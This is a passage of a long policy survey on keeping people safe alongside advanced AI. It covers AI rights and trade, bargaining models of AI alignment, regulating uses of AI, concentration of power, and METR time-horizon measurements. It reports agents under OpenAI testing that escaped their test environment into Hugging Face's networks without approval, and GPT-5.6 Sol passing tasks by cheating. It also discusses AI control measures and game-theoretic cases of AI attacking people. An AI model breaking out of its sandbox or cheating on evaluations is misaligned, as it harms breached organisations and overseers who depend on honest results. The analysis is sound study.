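In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Against an attacker, it gets a payoff of 1,000 rather than 0, and against a peaceful opponent it gets 5,000 rather than 3,000. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

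One possible remedy is to protect AI systems from deletion and forced changes to their goals, much as animal-cruelty laws protect animals from the worst treatment. A company could still make its system work for it. In the paper's example, the system's payoff would then be 1,500 for obeying and 1,000 for attacking, so it would obey. But this peace is fragile, because the system would attack if it expected only 900 from obeying. If people became kinder and left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them. People would also be tempted to withdraw the protection later, because they lose whatever the system gains from it.

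### How rights could lead to repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, all of which corporations already have. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But courts could enforce smaller bargains. An AI system might supply a cancer cure in return for computing power, use that power for its own goals, and later offer something else. Each exchange would benefit both sides, and an attack would mean losing all future exchanges.

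In a simple extension of their game, peace depends on how long the AI expects trade to last. Suppose each year of trade is worth 100 to each side. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings a one-off gain of 2,000, so the AI will keep the peace only if it expects more than twenty years of trade. If trade has a 10 percent chance of ending after each year, the AI can expect ten years, worth 1,000, and it attacks. If the chance is 4 percent, it can expect 25 years, worth 2,500, and it keeps the peace. Each side must also trust the other to stay peaceful, because attacking is still the best response to an attack.

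The rights would also make it possible to impose duties on AI systems, since a system that owns property can be fined. The two authors consider political rights probably unnecessary, although Goldstein recommends them in his paper on war. They write that a ban on building such systems until researchers can make them safe "might be wise, if feasible", but they see many obstacles to it. Their proposal is meant for a world where people build such systems anyway.

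They also set aside systems that could reliably overpower humanity, since these may need nothing from people. They do not assume that every superintelligent system is in this group, because comparative advantage might keep people useful long after AI has surpassed them. Their case for peace therefore depends partly on an argument like Smith's.

Mohseni replies that rights support trade only while the AI gains more from trading than from defecting, and that the gains from trade disappear as AI becomes independent of people. In the example above, an AI that expects to need nobody in ten years has only 1,000 of trade left to lose, so the incentive to attack returns before people have become useless. This reply is consistent with Salib and Goldstein's argument, since they never claimed that trade would restrain the most powerful systems, but it suggests that rights may protect people only for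 a limited time.

Property rights might even shorten that time, because a system that can buy robots and power stations can depend less on people. Salib and Goldstein consider the related worry that AI systems would use their rights to gain power. They answer that the incentives for peace are robust enough for the rights to do more good than harm wherever they have any effect. But those incentives come from expected future trade, which a system reduces if it uses its earnings to replace its human suppliers.

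### A law that protects people who have nothing to sell

The economist Robin Hanson does not expect people to stay useful. In a 2009 passage that appears in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need a country that respects their property. Hanson thinks that if the robots kept the peace with people through the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they owned in a very rich world.

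Using the same law for people and robots matters because robots with different goals might need secure property to deal with one another. If taking people's savings made every robot's property less secure, the robots would have a selfish reason to leave those savings alone, even if they did not share human values.

However, a society can enforce property rights among its members and deny them to outsiders. European settlers in North America relied on courts and land titles among themselves while taking land from indigenous peoples. Robots could likewise respect one another's property rights and deny them to people, unless mistreating people weakened the law that the robots depended on.

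Mohseni asks who would enforce the law once people had lost their leverage. If another AI enforced it, people would depend on how much that AI cared about them. If the constraint were built into the AI, it would be a form of alignment.

Hanson could reply that many self-interested AI systems might enforce the law together without any of them caring about people. In Mohseni's model, any breakdown of law caused by robbing people would count as another loss to AI from conflict. If people needed a fifth of all resources, that loss would have to exceed a fifth of what independent AI systems could produce to deter them. If AI systems could easily rewrite the law to exclude people, the loss would be far smaller.

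### AI that no longer needs people

Matthew Barnett is more optimistic about AI that does not depend on people. In a forum post titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Barnett (2024) wrote that Salib and Goldstein's work matched many of his own thoughts about governing AI. His essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), as Mohseni reports it, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. People who want only material goods need few resources to be satisfied, so an AI with limited goals would gain little by taking what they have. If their needs came to a thousandth of the world's resources, an AI that already had the rest could increase its holdings by only about 0.1 percent, and even a small risk of damage in a fight could outweigh that gain.

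Mohseni replies that an AI that wants the same land, energy and materials as people could harm them without going to war, by outbidding them. Smith's essay gives two human precedents. Farm businesses use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. In both cases, demand from richer buyers elsewhere diverted resources that local people needed.

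Cheap material needs would also not be enough if people valued being able to correct AI. Mohseni gives a formula for the alignment they would then need when the AI has full bargaining power and no amount of extra consumption would make up for losing all control. At a minimum, the AI's alignment must be

ρḡ / (ρḡ + *c*)

where ρ (rho) is the probability that people correct the AI if they have full control, ḡ is how fully the AI achieves its goal, from 0 to 1, and *c* is the weight people place on control. If ḡ is 1 and both ρ and *c* are 0.5, the minimum is 0.5. If people became certain to correct the AI, it would rise to about 0.67. Capability does not appear in the formula.

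### When Mohseni's conclusion weakens

Barnett's argument is much stronger if AI goals can be satisfied. Mohseni tested combinations of conditions that were bad for people, in which AI had high independence and bargaining power and people lost heavily if bargaining failed. The median alignment people needed was 0.984 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, but 0.511 if it did not. With limited goals, people would still need AI to care about them in most of these cases, but its alignment would not have to be nearly perfect. However, developers would have to give AI systems limited goals deliberately, and Salib and Goldstein stress that nobody yet knows how to set a system's goals reliably.

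People may also keep finding new work. Smith notes that the median American earned about 50 percent more after inflation in 2022 than in 1974, despite decades of automation, and that nobody worked in digital media marketing in 1950. Mohseni acknowledges that a steady supply of new tasks could keep AI dependent on people. But they would have to be tasks that AI could not do, or could do only by giving up more valuable work. They would also have to be worth more to AI than the resources people need.

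The third possibility is that AI makes people's own resources more productive as quickly as it becomes more capable itself. Mohseni says that the required alignment would then stay bounded below 1. The previous section gave the requirement for a fully independent AI with full bargaining power as κ / (κ + 1.84), which holds when *s* is 5. For any *s*, it is

κ / (κ + *s*/e)

where κ is the AI's capability, *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands, and e is about 2.72. People need a share of 1/*s* to be as well off as before AI. If *s* = 5κ, the κ cancels and leaves 1 / (1 + 5/e), which is about 0.35.

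| AI capability κ | Share needed if *s* = 5 | Alignment required | Share needed if *s* = 5κ | Alignment required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.35 |

When *s* = 5κ, people need only a 0.2/κ share of the resources. The AI could produce κ with all the resources, so giving people that share always reduces its output by 0.2 units, however capable it becomes. An AI with no alignment would still refuse, because it would lose some output.

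This works only if human productivity keeps pace with capability. If *s* grew with the square root of κ, as *s* = 5√κ, the required alignment would be 0.84 at κ = 100 and 0.98 at κ = 10,000. Productivity that grows more slowly than capability would therefore delay the problem but not remove it.

At κ = 100, with *s* = 5κ, people would have to live as well as they did before AI on 0.2 percent of the resources they had then. Mohseni doubts that such reductions can continue indefinitely, because a person needs a minimum of land, food and energy that technology cannot reduce. Smith's limit on data centres could reserve that minimum for people, if governments could still enforce the limit.

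## The case for regulating people and uses of AI

Supporters of restraint and supporters of trade both ask how humanity as a whole can stay safe alongside AI in general. Their critics think lawmakers should focus on particular people and what they do with AI. Some of these critics argue that a system gains power only when someone connects it to money, machines or decisions, so the law should govern those connections. Others fear the gap between the few people who control AI and everyone else, which could grow even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

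### Intelligence and power

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for regulating uses of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society while remaining tools that people controlled. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that this determines who will have power.

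Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool, so an AI system should be compared with people who have AI of their own, not with people working unaided. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

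Chess is an exception, since a human partner can hardly do better than play the engine's moves. They think few important tasks are like chess, because speed rarely matters so much. When it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people control the whole. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If either prediction is wrong, their comparison is less reassuring, because a person who can only defer to a system adds little control over it.

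Narayanan and Kapoor argue that growing capability leads to loss of control only if it first turns into power. Researchers who fear superintelligence mostly expect capable systems to become powerful, and try to make them safe through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop capable systems from becoming powerful. They borrow methods from computer security and engineering, such as giving a system only the access its task needs, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. They don't want a person to approve every action, because a reviewer with thousands of decisions to check will approve them without thinking.

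In the loan example, a regulator could set rules that don't depend on how well the lender's system bargains. It could let the system propose terms but not sign contracts, require the lender to delete the system's copy of the applicant's bank records after the negotiation, and give the applicant two weeks to cancel.

The two authors accept some arguments from asymmetry, though they reject the idea that AI's superiority to people is itself the danger. Consumers struggle to judge how safe a product is, and the authors list labelling and certification among the remedies for that information gap. They also suggest mandatory negotiations between AI companies and news publishers, because the AI companies have much more power.

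The Knight First Amendment Institute's earlier essay *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* reaches a similar view with a different argument. It says regulators should treat an AI tool and the institution using it as one system, and ask what policy that system carries out. The same model could help a lender find reliable borrowers whom other banks overlook, or desperate ones who will pay 14 percent interest. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a single field may be too broad to regulate as one category. In lending, software that reads scanned payslips carries very different risks from software that decides who gets a loan, but a law that labelled all lending "high-risk" would treat them alike.

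### Why they expect AI to spread slowly

Regulating uses is practical only if regulators have time to anticipate them. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators will have that time, because an advance in AI methods has no effect on the economy until someone builds a product from it and organisations change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it.

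The need for safety slows the adoption of AI further. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. Hospitals have also learned to be cautious. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis.

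The essay's adoption figures are now old. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The economic prediction has held up better than those figures alone would show. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say Thompson agrees with them about jobs, since growth was average and American unemployment was below 5 percent, but thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities are dangerous enough to justify extraordinary restrictions on companies.

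Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow adoption does not protect against criminals. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new system, while an attacker can use it against the hospital the day it comes out. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects more of their essay, including its claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are limits on how fast AI can progress, and that control can be enough without alignment.

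### Access that nobody granted

If people decide what a system can reach, they decide how much power it has. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) treats the incident as a warning to every company using agents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) stresses that no human knew of or approved this access. It also notes that the escape was limited, since the models themselves kept running on OpenAI's computers.

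The episode is a problem for the argument in the 2025 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that organisations would not trust a system with important decisions until it had behaved well in less important ones, and that a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly would be shut down and redesigned if it stole them. They placed most of AI's risks in deployment rather than development. But these agents were still under evaluation, so no customer had yet been able to reject them. Finding a way out of a test environment is also a capability, so capability and access are less separate than they would have to be for the argument to hold.

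Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company rather than its agents. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she says OpenAI neglected basic engineering precautions. She argues that talk of autonomous machines lets the company avoid responsibility and advertise how powerful its products are.

In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor took a position between hers and that of alignment researchers in their newsletter's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They think known methods would have prevented the break-in, and they want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. But they no longer describe the remaining work as routine. They write that controlling agents is "not a solved problem", and that more capable agents will stay controllable only if companies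 and governments invest enough in research, usable tools, and organisations that adopt them. To slow the industry down, they propose standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

This reply is reasonable, but the information gap still matters. If more capable agents need stronger controls, a regulator has to know how capable an agent is to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. The law could still regulate the company and its conduct, as Narayanan and Kapoor want.

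### The argument against non-proliferation

Non-proliferation policies limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring a licence to build a model or by banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Having only a handful of developers to watch is an advantage if AI might escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor think such policies would fail and make other dangers worse.

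On this argument, they would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling. In a 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium, which few can make. They write that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. To preserve even that lead, a government would have to control which models companies release, and perhaps what researchers publish. Narayanan and Kapoor call a policy extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who have not caused the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

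America has tried such controls before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower rule against knowingly helping someone commit a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations lifted most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

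They recommend resilience instead, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For phishing, where criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords, this means filtering mail and protecting browsers. Training a model to refuse is much less effective, because the model cannot distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud. For biological weapons, resilience means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

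Resilience requires a competent government, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the United States has done little of the work. Schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. Banning a model requires much less of the state, which partly explains the appeal of a ban. Even a delay of a few months could be valuable if defenders used it to repair their software, which is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor accept voluntary testing before release. The disagreement is over whether a government that failed to prepare during the last delay would use another one better.

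### Whether restrictions entrench incumbents

A restriction can also protect the companies that already lead. If a licence cost $20 million, a firm with $20 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it, while a start-up with $10 million could not afford one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect non-proliferation to leave fewer competitors and fewer models. When thousands of products rely on one model, a flaw in it exposes all of them, just as worms once spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. Only researchers inside the licensed companies would have the access needed for serious safety research.

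Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's agents has become the standard example. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the company could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) identifies the model as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and adds that some American firms had special access to the blocked abilities. The restrictions therefore weakened the victim without stopping the attack, which came from inside one of the companies that imposed them. Nvidia responded by launching the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 companies and other organisations that promise to share open defensive tools. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs AI, so it also gains when more organisations run their own models.

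The example is good evidence against keeping defensive tools from defenders, but weaker evidence against restrictions in general, because a licensing scheme could give vetted defenders full access. Someone would have to draw up the list of vetted defenders, though, and a company might not discover it had been left off until an attack had begun. Lawmakers could also reduce the cost to small firms by applying a rule only to the largest developers.

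None of this is a case against regulation as such. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell warns against using Narayanan and Kapoor's work to oppose laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. In the 2025 essay, concentration of power is one of the risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology, because people and organisations will use AI to advance their own interests.

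### When a few people control AI

The owner of a perfectly obedient AI system would fully control it, but could also gain much more power over everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought, describes an extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. People who seize power illegally have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI could do those jobs, a small group might no longer need anyone else's cooperation. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him, an engineer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later adopts, or a company's executives could keep AI's best planning and hacking abilities for themselves.

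Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their expectation that AI will be adopted slowly and cautiously does not cover this scenario. An army may be cautious about new weapons in peacetime, but someone planning a coup has little reason to wait for normal procurement.

Even without a coup, citizens could lose their economic bargaining power once companies and states can get their work done by AI, as Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about institutions in general, but Drago and Laine draw attention to the people who would own the AI. Mohseni cites both to support the point that if AI remains a tool, the alignment problem moves from the machines to those who control them. In that case, the second party in his model is a group of people, and α measures how much they care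 about everyone else.

That change affects his assumption that the stronger party's goals are insatiable. A rich person can consume only so much, so the owners of AI might leave plenty for others even if they care little about them. But a ruler's desire for control over other people may have no limit.

### The chokepoint result

Mohseni proves that, in general, leverage requires a chokepoint, meaning control over something AI cannot get elsewhere. People don't keep their leverage just because AI needs something from them, as the example of the two competing mining towns in the previous section illustrates.

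Suppose a country's factories make chips worth $100 billion a year to the owners of AI, and could earn $10 billion making something else. If nobody else can make the chips, any price between those figures benefits both sides, and an even split of the gain gives the country $55 billion. If a second country can make the same chips in the same quantity, each will undercut the other until the price falls to $10 billion. If the chips then become worth $1,000 billion, a sole supplier's price rises to $505 billion, but competing suppliers still get $10 billion.

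The two countries could recover their leverage by selling jointly, and Mohseni mentions such coalitions. Competition among AI companies helps the sellers, because rival buyers push the price up. But sellers lose that protection if the buyers are copies of one model or belong to one developer, since they may then bargain as one party. A merger of two chip suppliers could therefore strengthen people's bargaining position with AI, while a merger of two AI companies would weaken it.

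Some proposals would govern AI by controlling chips and data centres. Mohseni's result implies that such controls could preserve human leverage over AI, but that leverage would belong to whoever ran them. In his example of a small group controlling what AI needs, everyone else depends on how that group treats them. Limits on computing might therefore protect the officials who set them and the companies that already own the chips long before they protect a loan applicant.

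The result assumes that the suppliers are interchangeable and do not cooperate. It also leaves politics out. If the officials who control the chips can lose an election, voters have some leverage even though they own no chips. That leverage would be weaker in a state that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes.

### Races concentrate power too

Even if AI is left unrestricted, a few people could end up controlling it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence before its rivals do, which assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that if so, the people who controlled the system would also gain unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to contain. A race would make this worse because the government would have to work quickly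 and in secret, without public input. The race could also start a war or produce a system that nobody could control.

For these reasons they call the situation a trust dilemma. Each side prefers restraint as long as the other is also restrained, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein describe. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, racing against a rival is worth 1, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. Inspections that raise *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 would change the decision, even if both states remained just as selfish.

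Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing. Their three risks are that a rival wins, that the race leads to war, and that people lose control of AI. They discuss concentrated power mainly as a problem between countries, in which one state with superintelligence could dominate the rest. They also report that some analysts think spies would soon copy any breakthrough, so no lead would last.

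How much a race would concentrate power depends on how quickly AI improves. Katzke and Futerman accept that if progress were gradual, rivals could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to this. An open model six months behind would then leave most people nearly as well equipped as the leaders. If AI began to improve itself very rapidly, a six-month lead could be decisive. Open models would also spread power less than they seem to, because a person with a free model and one computer cannot match a company running a million copies.

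### Rules that serve both concerns

Some rules reduce both the chance that people lose control of AI and the chance that a few people use AI to control everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals in a roughly similar way, by asking which would still help if their view of superintelligence were wrong.

| Rule | People losing control of AI | A few people controlling AI |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Helps, because outsiders learn of failures sooner | Helps, because staff can expose leaders who misuse AI |
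| Company liability for agents | Helps, because weak controls become expensive | Mostly helps, though large firms can absorb claims more easily |
| Limits on a system's access | Helps if the system cannot get round them | Helps if they also bind officials and executives |
| Verified agreements not to race | Helps, because developers have time for safety work | Helps against secret national projects, but gives inspectors power |
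| Licences for powerful models | May help, because there are fewer developers to watch | Hurts, because fewer firms compete and the state chooses them |
| Caps on computing | May help by slowing development | Depends on who holds the permits |
| Open release of models | Hurts, because nobody can recall a released model | Helps, but less for people without chips |

The conflicts are in the last three rows. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting open models and competition, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. But a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. It can repeal a licensing law, just as America eventually relaxed its encryption rules. A mistake in favour of openness is therefore harder to undo than one in favour of control, although officials and licensed companies would both have reasons to keep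 a licensing law.

The design of a rule can reduce the conflict. If a government capped computing power and gave out permits according to past use, the largest companies would receive most of them. If it instead auctioned the permits each year and paid the proceeds to citizens, the public would share the income and new firms could bid. The officials running the auction would still decide how much computing power anyone could have, so courts and a legislature would need the power to overrule them.

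## How far capability and information gaps can be measured

Every position in this debate relies on a claim about the size of the gap between people and AI. Rost's argument applies only once overseers can no longer judge a system, Mohseni's model contains a single number for AI's capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people who use AI to keep up with it. Researchers have measured parts of the gap, some of them carefully, but the results are hard to combine because AI is far ahead of people on some tasks and behind on others, and because the size of the gap depends on which people are compared with AI.

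### Capability in human working time

The best-known measure that uses human performance is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a 50 percent horizon of two hours would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

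For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours.) It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is about 12 hours and the 80 percent horizon is about 70 minutes, which makes *b* about 0.6. The curve predicts success on 66 percent of four-hour tasks and 40 percent of 24-hour tasks, so success falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at the horizon.

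*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, put the 50 percent horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It also found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR 2026). The later figures below come mostly from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The 80 percent figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from the technology writer Ramez Naam, who argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such charts exaggerate what AI can do at work.

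| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.8 hours | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | About 4 hours |

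The o3 and GPT-5 figures use the original task set, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest. Measured growth also depends on the success rate chosen. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4, but the 80 percent horizon grew by a factor of only 1.4. A researcher who can discard failed attempts may care about the 50 percent horizon, but a lender that lets a system sign contracts unsupervised should care about the 80 percent horizon, or about a 99 percent horizon, which METR does not report because estimating it would require many more tasks.

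### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Testers can find a system's horizon only if they have tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it completes. METR had about 230 tasks, and none took a person more than 30 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest.

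With so few informative tasks, the estimates depend more on the assumed shape of the curve. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that reasonable alternative curves would lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, changes that large would lower the 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to about 8 and raise the 80 percent horizon from 70 minutes to 140.

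How evaluators count cheating makes an even larger difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes passed tasks by cheating, and in June METR (2026) tried three ways of counting those attempts. Counting them as failures gave a 50 percent horizon of 11.3 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. An employer would count a faked result as a failure, but someone worried about systems escaping control might count it as a success, because the ability to get round rules is what worries them.

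Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also don't always reflect equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes people always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

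METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. However, the new tasks' lengths are partly estimates of how long people would take. Paying enough experts to spend several weeks on each task would be slow and expensive, so as AI improves, the human times used for comparison become less certain too.

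### Which people AI is compared with

METR's human testers are skilled, with about five years' relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project might finish much sooner. Naam cites estimates that the difference can be as much as tenfold, so a system with a 10-hour horizon by METR's measure might match only an hour of that person's work.

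The comparison also changes if people are allowed to use AI. METR let its human testers use language models on some tasks, while *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a similar exercise on machine-learning problems, uses an average AI researcher working without AI help as its standard. People with AI help would finish sooner, which would shorten the same system's measured horizon. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI systems with people who use AI, but the gap would then depend on what people can afford. The measured gap with the same system would differ between a bank manager using the latest model and a borrower using a free chatbot.

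### Uneven abilities

Success varies widely even among tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

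METR's newer tasks include some that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models on problems where a computer can check the answer, such as maths and code. This training is harder to apply where success is vague or takes months to confirm.

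OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' use of agents show similar variation. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports results from October and November 2026, when the company used agents daily on real projects. The agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring model training, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. These rates cover only the tasks that staff chose to delegate, so they will understate the agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents get better, as OpenAI warned.

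Naam uses such company data to argue that benchmarks are badly misleading. He calculates that AI is 80 percent reliable only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. If insiders are ten times faster than METR's testers, that explains all but a factor of three or four. The messiness of real work and Naam's adjustments may each explain some of the rest.

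A system can be unreliable and still very valuable, so its failure rate alone is not enough to judge its value. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's members or 30 percent of its computing power. The answers also show how much the staff now depend on the agents, though people who build a product may overvalue it.

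### Why a ranking of models leaves people out

Many discussions of AI progress use a single index, which can hide differences between areas of capability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. GPT-6 Astra also scored a record 170 in maths, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

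Indexes of this type are relative, like chess ratings. They predict results from the difference between a model's score and a test's difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every score and difficulty would not change the predictions. A score of 166 therefore has meaning only within the index. Unless people take the same tests, nobody can say whether a typical adult, or a typical engineer, would score 120 or 200.

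Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to a doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, which would be 2.8 doublings, or roughly sevenfold growth in the time horizon each year. But the conversion to hours is based on the times of METR's human testers, so it has every problem those times have, and it also extends the result beyond the tasks METR could measure.

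Experimenters who study oversight also have to rely on rankings. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) required judges who were less capable than the AI systems they judged. The researchers used benchmark leaderboards to check that the debating model, Claude Opus 4.5, was stronger than the AI judges. Leaderboards could not rank the human judges, so the researchers recruited people who were not experts in the subject. They call their measure of the asymmetry limited, but prefer it to creating an artificial gap by giving one side secret information.

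A high rank also does not mean that a system can do someone's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

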